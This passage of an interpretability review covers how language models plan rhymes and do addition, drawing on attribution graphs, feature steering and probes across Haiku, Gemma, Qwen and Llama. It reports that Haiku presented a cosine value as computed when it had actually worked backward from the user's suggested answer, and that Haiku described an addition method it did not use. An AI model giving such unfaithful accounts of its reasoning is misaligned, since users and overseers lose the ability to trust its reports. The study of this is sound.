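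One of the listed successes does not end in the injected word. For a poem about rain, injecting "rabbit" gave "Soft and slow like a timid hare". The researchers may have counted close synonyms as successes, which would slightly inflate the 70% figure. The example also suggests that the feature represents the animal and not just the word, since simply raising the probability of "rabbit" would not explain why the model wrote "hare".

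After the injection, the model usually put "green" at the end of the line, after several words that made it fit. This is some evidence against the explanation that the injection pushes the model towards "green" throughout the line, so that it prints the word as soon as the grammar allows. In Jacopin's small open models, by contrast, the injected word usually came out immediately, as the first word of the line, and the rhyme did not change.

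The poems also bear on the retrieval view. Haiku might have adapted a verse in its training data that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", but a stored rhyming couplet would not supply a line that abandons the rhyme to end in "green". The model may still retrieve individual phrases, such as the one about the white rabbit, but it selects phrases that lead to a given ending. This is closer than the Dallas result to assembling a plan, which Kambhampati doubts language models can do. It is an easy case, though, because a line of verse has few parts that can interfere with one another, unlike the block-stacking problems he used.

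### Injected plans and the model's own

When researchers inject "green", they supply the plan themselves. The model may be able to write towards a word placed on the newline without ever putting one there in normal use. The 70% figure therefore measures how well the model follows a plan it has been given, not how often it makes one itself.

The graphs for "rabbit" and "like" help to answer this objection because they come from an ordinary run, with no words injected. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were still active on the newline, with connections back to the rhyme sound and forward to the later words. The injection experiments show that such activity at the newline can control the line. The two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses, since the graphs describe a replacement model and the injections create an artificial state.

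Suppressing "rabbit" helps distinguish planning from improvisation because it changes the model's state without supplying another word. The model switched to "habit", the other candidate in the graph. That switch isn't decisive by itself, because few words rhyme with "grab it" and an improvising model that couldn't use "rabbit" might well choose "habit" too. But the researchers suppressed "rabbit" only at the newline, and this changed both the rhyme and the words before it. If the model were improvising, we wouldn't expect suppression there to change either one.

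In a project description on Manifund, a website for funding research and charitable projects, one group of researchers objected that Anthropic had provided only a single piece of evidence for a single prompt. This understates the evidence from the injection experiment, which covered 25 poems. The objection is more accurate about the model's own plans, because the published account traces the full circuit, including the effect on an intermediate word, for only one couplet. *What's the plan?* (2026) later formally defined forward and backward planning in order to measure them across many open models.

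#### Half of the poems

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their cross-layer transcoder may have lacked features for some of the planned words, or that the model may not always plan. If the transcoder missed planned words, Haiku could plan nearly all of its rhymes, but if the model often improvises, the rabbit couplet shows only one of its methods.

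The injection results can't settle this. If the 25 poems resemble the ones in which the researchers looked for planned words, a 70% success rate means that injection must sometimes have worked in poems where they found no plan. The model may have had a plan that the transcoder missed, or it may have been improvising but could follow a plan once injection supplied one.

Another graph from the same study suggests that Haiku may sometimes work without a plan. The researchers asked it to combine the first letters of four words, which spelled "BOMB". They found separate features promoting the individual letters, but no internal representation of the whole word before the model had printed it. A gap in the transcoder might again explain this absence, but the model's errors support the researchers' reading. It had roughly a 10% chance of producing a misspelling such as "BOMBO" or "BOMH", as one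 would expect if it were putting the word together from pieces.

The result on spelling out initials shows that the method doesn't always find a plan when researchers look for one. It doesn't show that Haiku improvises its rhymes, because spelling out initials is a very different task from writing verse. Models can improvise rhymes, though. The open models that Hanna and Ameisen traced began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound near the end.

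The couplet also involves only a simple plan. Haiku seems to represent the alternative rhyme words by activating a feature for each one at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for more complex goals, which can't all have a ready-made feature. They suggest that features might combine to represent such goals, but don't explain how.

### Fitting a calculation to a suggested answer

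Lindsey and colleagues found a second case of working backward, in a maths problem. Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and then multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The attribution graph showed that it had instead divided the user's 4 by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. When the researchers inhibited the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, Haiku correctly found 8 whatever the user suggested. The cosine example is evidence that a later goal can determine an earlier step, but not that the model can set the goal itself,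 since the user had supplied the answer. The graph also can't show why the model attended to the hint.

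## Addition by parallel rough and exact paths

Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine, but it correctly adds any two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such sums, so a model could have memorised all the answers, or it could have learned a procedure, such as adding the ones and carrying. Addition is therefore a small test of the retrieval view, and researchers can check every case.

### A bag of heuristics

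Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that models do something in between. They studied four open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on problems such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for most of the model's performance.

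The researchers then plotted each neuron's activity against the two operands. One neuron was most active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to an operand in a certain range, or to an answer that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron follows a rule too crude to pick out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but many of them raise 158's score a little, so it gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute in no particular order.

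The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B to at least one type of rule. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because they defined the types after looking at the neurons and the match only had to exceed 60%. Their knockout tests are better evidence. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other problems. The remaining accuracy makes sense if several rules support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the rules that applied to each problem, left almost no correct answers.

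The rules also help explain mistakes. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models combine many memorised rules, rather than following a robust algorithm or memorising answers. Their experiments provide little evidence about whether some rules feed into others, which an attribution graph can show.

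### 36 + 59 in Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Haiku and found that the model computes the approximate size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. On the rough path, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. These labels are approximate, since 36 plus 60 is 96. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, where the underscore stands for any digit, and that feature activates another for sums ending in 5.

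Another path also estimates the size of the sum, with moderate precision. The paths converge on features for sums ending in 95, and Haiku outputs "95".

A rough total and a last digit determine the answer if the rough total narrows the sum to at most ten consecutive numbers, because any ten consecutive numbers include each last digit exactly once. For example, if the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the exact path gives a last digit of 5, the answer has to be 95.

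A wider window may leave the answer ambiguous. The eleven numbers from 85 to 95 include two that end in 5, as do any twenty consecutive numbers. A misplaced window can also produce an error of exactly ten. For example, if the correct sum is 95, a window from 84 to 93 gives 85, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

The tens digits of the operands don't narrow the answer enough. A number in the thirties plus one in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. Schoolchildren choose between them by carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15. The rough path can do without the carry if it uses more than the tens digits. For example, if it represents each operand to within 2, its total is off by at most 4, which gives a window of nine numbers, too few to include both 85 and 95. The model's paths raise and lower the scores of possible answers instead of setting strict limits,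 so a slightly wide window would make the model less certain but not necessarily wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in their 18-layer research model, but with less precise features. That model got 98.6% of the sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku. They suggest that the imprecision may explain its lower accuracy, which would fit the calculation above.

### Why the model needs a lookup step

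To find out what each feature does, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the feature's activity at the equals sign. They plotted the results on a square grid, called an operand plot, with one operand along each side. A feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, because pairs with the same sum, such as 1 + 94 and 2 + 93, lie along a diagonal. A feature that depends on one operand appears as stripes, a feature for rough size appears as a blob or band, and the "_6 + _9" feature appears as a grid of regularly spaced dots.

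These plots completely describe a feature's behaviour on two-digit addition, which isn't possible for a feature such as "Texas". The plots also exposed mistakes. When the researchers had only ordinary text examples, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, because the next number in those examples usually ended in 5. The researchers point out that such mistakes must be harder to avoid with vaguer concepts.

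The difference matters because a feature that reads the operands directly can't recognise a sum in one step. Such a feature adds up a contribution from each operand and becomes active if the total passes its threshold. For operands a and b, its input is

u(a) + v(b) + k

where u and v can be any functions and k is a constant. Now suppose that a feature is active whenever the sum is 5. It must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But swapping the second operands gives the same total input:

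[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

The constant k appears twice on each side, so it cancels. If both inputs on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

A feature for a left operand ending in 6 and a right operand ending in 9 has no such problem, because swapping the second operands of two such sums gives two sums of the same kind. The model can therefore recognise particular pairs of digits first and combine them in a later layer. Ameisen and colleagues found this arrangement in the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features that promote numbers ending in 5. They call the whole network a "Graph of Heuristics",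 since simple rules feed into more precise ones and almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

The constraint applies to ordinary neurons as well as to transcoder features, so the transcoder doesn't create the need for an intermediate step. The division into digit pairs might come from the transcoder, since the original neurons could distribute the same computation differently.

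### Suppressing parts of the circuit

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for an operand's last digit weakened the whole last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the operands' rough size had the opposite effect. These results agree with the graph, but Haiku's answers are more informative, as in the Dallas tests.

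Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made Haiku confidently answer 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features made Haiku answer 91, though by the same logic the answer should have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

Even the 98 is puzzling, because nothing in the graph explains why a model with a suppressed 6 should behave as if it had read 9 twice. And if the rough path centred on 92, the nearest number ending in 8 would be 88, not 98. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits. The two results are good evidence that Haiku handles size and last digit separately, but they don't confirm exactly how it gets the last digit.

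Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup features spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers. This fits the simple account better, because the remaining rough information should narrow the sum to a small range but not to a single number. The size of the range also suggests that the rough information is more precise than it needs to be. Suppressing the later "sum ends in 95" features spread the answer over a wider range.

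### The same feature outside arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "_6 + _9" feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where a measurement had started at minute 6 and the model had to predict the end time, minute 45. In another table, costs rose from $26,880 to $35,820, and the model was presumably adding about 9 to 26, in thousands.

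The researchers' most detailed example is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next item is the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. The graph contained five features that the researchers recognised from ordinary addition. It also had features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0, so rough size and last digit are again represented separately.

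Haiku could have memorised that volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, since scientific papers contain many such references. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with a "_9 + _9" feature. Haiku's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if it adds the last digits. This is clearer evidence than the answers of 98 and 91, because the graph predicted the new digit in advance.

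Swapping in the "_9 + _9" feature seems to have changed a step in the calculation, rather than supplying the last digit directly by promoting any number ending in 8. Suppressing the original lookup feature had only a weak direct effect on the year, and most of that feature's influence came through later features for sums and outputs.

A sum can also be an intermediate result. For the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly gives 27. In the graph, the "4 + 5" features promote the answer "9" by default, but they also feed into features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features detect the type of expression and favour the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this may be a general strategy for reusing calculations. They don't know how the model detects that a table or a reference calls for addition.

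Haiku describes its method differently. When the researchers asked how it had got its answer to 36 + 59, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They made a graph for this longer prompt and found the same input, lookup and sum features as before. Haiku was partly right, since it does combine the 6 and the 9, but it left out the rough path and described a carry that the researchers didn't find. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carry elsewhere in the model.

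Lindsey and colleagues think the model's explanation of how it adds is wrong because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a separate process. If so, asking a model how it reached an answer may only reveal how people usually describe the task.

### Addition on a set of dials

In February 2025, a month before the Haiku results, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more orderly account. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same range of sums. They found that these models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

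helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The researchers fitted the matrix C to the model's activity. The first entry gives the number's position on the line, and each period T gives its position on one circle. On the circle with period 10, for example, all numbers ending in 6 share the same position.

To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each dial. This is the "clock" method that Nanda and colleagues had found in a one-layer network trained on modular addition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* contrasts it with a slide rule, which adds numbers as lengths along a line. For 36 + 59, the dials would show:

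| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total angle | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum ends in 95 |

The other dials are useful because neighbouring numbers on the dial with period 100 are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. On the dial with period 10, they are 36° apart. Combining the noisy period-100 dial with the reliable period-10 dial works much like Haiku's rough and exact paths. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every dial but different positions on the line.

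Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by changing the first operand in a prompt, then replacing the activity at that operand with a helix fitted to the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they substituted the model's real activity for that number. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13 points, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses to add.

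The researchers have less evidence about the addition itself. In GPT-J, attention heads move the operands' helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But the researchers couldn't isolate how the model computes the sum's helix from the operands' helices. They suspect that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). The sum's helix also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

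The clock and the bag of heuristics may be compatible accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark drew their conclusions partly from the same models as Nikankin's group, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a neuron that responds to every tenth number can count as either a rule about last digits or a reading from one of the clock's dials. Ameisen and colleagues regard Haiku's features as high-precision and low-precision versions of the clock method, but they also found important features that don't fit it, including one for numbers that start with 9, which aren't evenly spaced. The clock may describe how a model represents numbers, and the features how it computes with them.

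### Later tests in open models

Researchers still disagree about how orderly the process is. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into algorithmic and heuristic explanations, and tries to connect the two with a layer-by-layer account of how Llama 3 8B adds.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that models do arithmetic in a more structured way than the bag of heuristics suggests. They found separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits, even in models that read a number such as 347 as a single token. In one example, they copied the activity of the "ones" group from a run on 261 + 512 = 773 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578, and only the last digit of the answer changed, giving 573.

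In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of additions when they targeted the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. On average, 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of the 8B model belonged to at least one of these groups, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

This supports the exact last-digit path in Haiku but conflicts with the rough path, since an exact tens digit would make a rough total unnecessary. But Baeumel and colleagues' main tests used only sums without carries, where the digits don't affect one another and separate groups can produce the whole answer. The rough path matters most for sums like 36 + 59, where the ones digits change the tens digit. They report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms, but they examined this only in a supplementary experiment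 on Llama 3 8B.

Independent evidence also suggests that models reuse arithmetic components. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as plain arithmetic, word problems and Python code. They identified the important neurons for each format separately and found a small set common to all three. Removing this set badly damaged performance, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

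When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two runs had the same operands and the researchers copied activity from the later layers, where the model is already producing its answer. They may often have copied the answer itself. The result does show that the same neurons can deliver an answer regardless of format.

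Those neurons don't always do the same job. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons fell into exactly the same rule categories in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 31%. Naganna and colleagues also studied only models that hadn't been trained as assistants, and none of their formats differed from ordinary arithmetic as much as a journal reference does.

### Memorised parts and new combinations

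These findings support the retrieval view in one respect, because Haiku seems to have memorised the table of one-digit sums and looks up 6 + 9 instead of working it out.

The retrieval view is less able to explain the next step. The same table entry contributes to every sum of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9, and the model combines it with a separate estimate of size. Memorising "36 + 59 = 95" as a whole wouldn't help Haiku date a volume of *Polymer*, and it wouldn't explain why changing one digit pair turns 1995 into 1998. The model has stored parts and a way to combine them, which is the kind of composition the retrieval view rules out.

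The small-model objection is also weaker here, because researchers have found last-digit and rough-size rules in open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and related features in Haiku, a production model. But none of these models has clearly learned a complete, exact algorithm like the one Nanda and colleagues found in their one-layer network.

Whether Haiku's method counts as an algorithm depends partly on how well it extends to longer numbers. It works on every two-digit sum but would be much harder to use on long numbers. To add two six-digit numbers with a rough total and one exact digit, the model would need to estimate the total to within about one part in 100,000. Otherwise, it would need exact paths for more of the digits. The school method handles longer numbers by repeating the same step.

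## 2025 and 2026: tests of planning in open models

The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes comes mainly from one fully traced couplet and an injection experiment on 25 poems. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat these tests because they have no access to Haiku's internal activity, so since August 2025 several groups have looked for planning in open models. Their conclusions range from no planning on the same couplet to planning in every model a group tested, partly because they define planning differently.

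### The same couplet in Gemma 2 2B

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning in a way that software can check. A feature counts as planning for a later word if it passes two tests. The first, future-token encoding, requires that the feature's direction, read as if it were the model's final output, give that word one of the highest scores. The second, precursor influence, requires that subtracting a multiple of the feature at an early position change the next token, change at least one token between that token and the later word, and remove the later word from the output. They call it improvisation if a feature encodes the word but affects the output only at the step just before the word appears.

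The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B continued the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both tests at any point in the line. The prediction of "habit" drew on features for sounds such as "et" and on features for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last step. Gemma apparently produced a rhyme that fits both the sound and the sense without planning it, so a good rhyme is not evidence of planning.

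The negative result is less certain than a positive one would be, because the sparse autoencoders could have missed a planned word. They cover only the MLP outputs and came from the base model (the version before instruction tuning).

#### Planning in short programs

Nainani and colleagues then tested the instruction-tuned model on 60 short Python exercises that it solves correctly. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not label the other 36. Sometimes the later word already appeared in the prompt, so the model might simply have been attending to it. In other cases, steering turned the output into nonsense.

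One exercise asks for a list of pairs sorted by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. Features promoting "1" are active before the model writes the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so it left out the sorting rule and failed the exercise. The researchers interpret this as the model writing the comma because it is planning to write "1" later.

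This is weaker evidence than the rabbit couplet. The search covers 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position for each prediction, and some will have a common token such as "1" among their top ten by chance. The researchers report cases where one of the ten was a future token and the rest seemed unrelated to the task. Precursor influence doesn't rule out such accidents, because almost any disturbance that sends a program down a different path will change the next token and later ones, and remove the target.

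In another of their examples, the model has to compute the nth tetrahedral number, and they trace its plan to write the "2" in the factor (n + 2) back to the word "find" in the instructions. But a transformer reads from left to right, so at "find" the model hasn't yet read what it is supposed to find. The feature there can't have represented a plan for this formula.

The base model solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. On the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign produced the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan. But the sample is small, and the planning exercises may simply be harder.

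### Forward and backward planning as separate conditions

Hanna and Ameisen treat the two parts of planning as separate conditions. Suppose a model has read n tokens and contains a representation of some later word or concept t:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so t is not simply the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation causes the model to output a context that suits t.

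They count a model as planning only if a single representation meets the conditions for both forward and backward planning. In the text "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. For backward planning, the Austin representation would also have to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

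Both conditions are causal, and one of their experiments shows why this matters. They asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence introducing an animal. In the best cases, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activity at the end of the prompt. They then replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the model usually still wrote the original animal. The information the probe found mostly didn't determine what the model wrote.

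### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test of both conditions uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can't reliably choose "an" over "a" unless it has some idea of the noun. They had Claude Sonnet 4, a later Anthropic model, generate 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an". They then filtered these by hand, rewrote some, and used them to test models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. In a similar subtraction task, if there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, the model should write "is" before "1", but most other answers require "are".

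| Qwen-3 model | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed | Features for the planned noun, when "an" is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | Never | Fails | Few |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just under half the time | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 8 billion | Sometimes, more often than 4 billion | Always | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Always | Many in both cases |

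All the models were good at writing "a", the more common article. The smaller ones failed even though they could find the answer. In the subtraction task, they worked out the right number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

#### The accountant circuit

Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs for these prompts, using a separate transcoder for each layer. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" activate features that promote words beginning with "acc", and those features activate others that promote "an". As in Haiku, the features for the planned noun seem to be ordinary word features.

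To test the graphs, they set the noun features to zero on prompts the models had answered correctly, which made "an" less likely. They also multiplied the same features by five on prompts the models had answered incorrectly, which made "an" much more likely. The probability of "a" hardly changed in either case. Setting randomly chosen features to zero did some damage, but boosting random features never helped. The planned noun therefore seems to matter mainly when the model has to override its usual preference for "a".

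Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models have the connection from noun to article but often activate the noun features too weakly. Hanna and Ameisen call these circuits "nascent".

A second round of interventions tested whether the "accountant" direction points partly towards "an" in the model's output, which would make any further step unnecessary. This round froze all other features, so the noun features could act on the output only directly. Zeroing the noun features then did less harm than before, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of their effect must therefore pass through other features, as the graph predicts.

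A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word and begin to write it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found the same kind of circuit. Their reply is reasonable, but both tasks involve very limited planning, because the planned word comes immediately after the word it influences and the model has only two forms to choose from.

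The circuits also don't give the models a general ability to plan. In a Spanish version of the task, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it. The models had few features for the planned noun, and changing them had little effect. Results were better for Chinese measure words, which work somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and depend on the noun that follows. Swapping the planned nouns between ten sentences produced the expected measure word about 20% of the time in the weakest case and 52% in the best. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with tasks common in their training data.

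### Couplets in Qwen-3

To look for planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 opening lines for couplets and asked the models to complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% when including near-rhymes that share the same vowel.

#### Fetching the rhyme late

In one example, Qwen-3 14B followed the opening line "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". According to the attribution graph, the model began the second line with little planning. Around the middle of the line, features became active that detect the approaching end of a line of verse. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark that a line has ended. Attention then copied features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they stayed active until the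 model wrote "laid".

The graph can't show what makes the model look back, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this by intervention. Boosting the features for an approaching line end made the larger models rhyme more than two tokens early, and sometimes several times in one line. On couplets chosen because the model had rhymed them, suppressing these features reduced rhyming from 100% to below 20%. Suppressing the line-end features in the first line had a similar effect. The completions remained fluent in both cases, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

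This circuit is close to the improvising strategy that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku. The model stores the sound it has to match and uses it later to produce the rhyme.

#### Steering the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen next tested whether the sound features at the end of the first line could act as a plan. They multiplied these features by −3 and boosted the features for a different sound, taken from another couplet, to 7 times their normal value. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This rate is fairly high, given that the models rhyme correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention, and Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning.

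This is forward planning in a weaker sense than in Haiku, though. The "-ayed" features are active at the end of a line that ends in "stayed", so they may only represent the sound of that word. Haiku's "rabbit" features represented a specific word that had not yet appeared in the text.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, and in the two larger models it changed them more than random variation in sampling did. To test whether the new words led up to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines, then had the model complete them while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the new words had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the steered lines, but it did so about equally often after both. Without further steering, the models completed the steered lines with the original rhyme almost 60% of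 the time, so the new words did little to lead up to the new rhyme.

The largest models showed a slight trend in the expected direction, and a few graphs contained something closer to a plan. In one, a feature promoting "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting such features in unrelated stories sometimes made the model write a phrase that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding text to fit it.

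#### Why backward planning may come late

Both kinds of planning improve with model size in Qwen-3, but forward planning improves earlier. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each task requires different preparation. Knowing that "accountant" requires "an" does not help a model lead up to a rhyme. A model may therefore learn to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways to improve its predictions.

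Training may also do little to encourage planning. A model learning to predict existing text always sees the correct preceding words. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", the next step still begins from "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued in 2024 that this reduces the pressure to plan. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure in models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs, because these models must continue from what they wrote, even when they prepared poorly. They didn't test this explanation.

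### Rhyme sounds in 23 models

*What's the plan?* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion with a simpler method that needs no transcoders. It tests 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The method averages a model's activity over 85 opening lines that end in one rhyme sound, such as "-ing", and subtracts this from the average for another, such as "-ight". It then multiplies the difference by 1.5 and adds it to the model's activity at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

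When steered at the best layer and position, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme without steering. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Without it, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether such words lead up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then asked the model for a new last word. Only the remaining words could now make one rhyme sound more likely than another. All 23 models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new sound about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. The researchers conclude that all of these models plan implicitly, starting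 at 1 billion parameters.

The test can't fully separate planning for a sound from staying on a subject. Words ending in "-ight" include "light", "night" and "bright", so the average difference may carry some of their shared meaning as well as their sound. A line about golden light would then tend to end in "light" even if the model hadn't planned its rhyme. The researchers balanced the vocabulary in some rhyme groups, which should reduce the bias towards a single word but wouldn't remove a theme the whole group shares. Sounds such as "-ip" are a fairer test because their words have less meaning in common.

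They also found the effect in answers to questions. In all 23 models, steering from "eye" towards "heart" made the model more likely to write "a" and less likely to write "an" before the noun. In a harder test, Gemma 3 27B had to complete "Now there" with a verb and the number of keys left. On one prompt whose correct answer was 3, steering made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt themselves, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the number in some way other than through the verb. But this prompt was unusually responsive to steering, which changed the answer from 3 to 1 only about 9% of the time across all such prompts.

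### Where the rhyme is stored and where it is used

Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The last word supplies the rhyme sound as part of the input, so changing the model's activity there is almost like giving it a different first line, and an improvising model would also respond to that. An effect at the line break, however, shows at least that the model has moved the rhyme information there before starting the new line.

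Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested for rhyme planning in 14 models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyme word from the model's activity at different positions, and tested them on 200 more. On ordinary text, similar probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average, probes at the line break did far better. Their advantage over probes at the first word of the new line grew with model size in all three model families.

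Judged by probes alone, most large models would appear to store a plan at the line break. Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information. They took pairs of opening lines that differ in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activity at one position from one run into the other. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they copied the activity of all layers at that position.

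| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B clearly used the line break. In the others, the rhyme sound could be read there but had almost no effect on the output. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may passively pick up the sound by attending to the preceding word.

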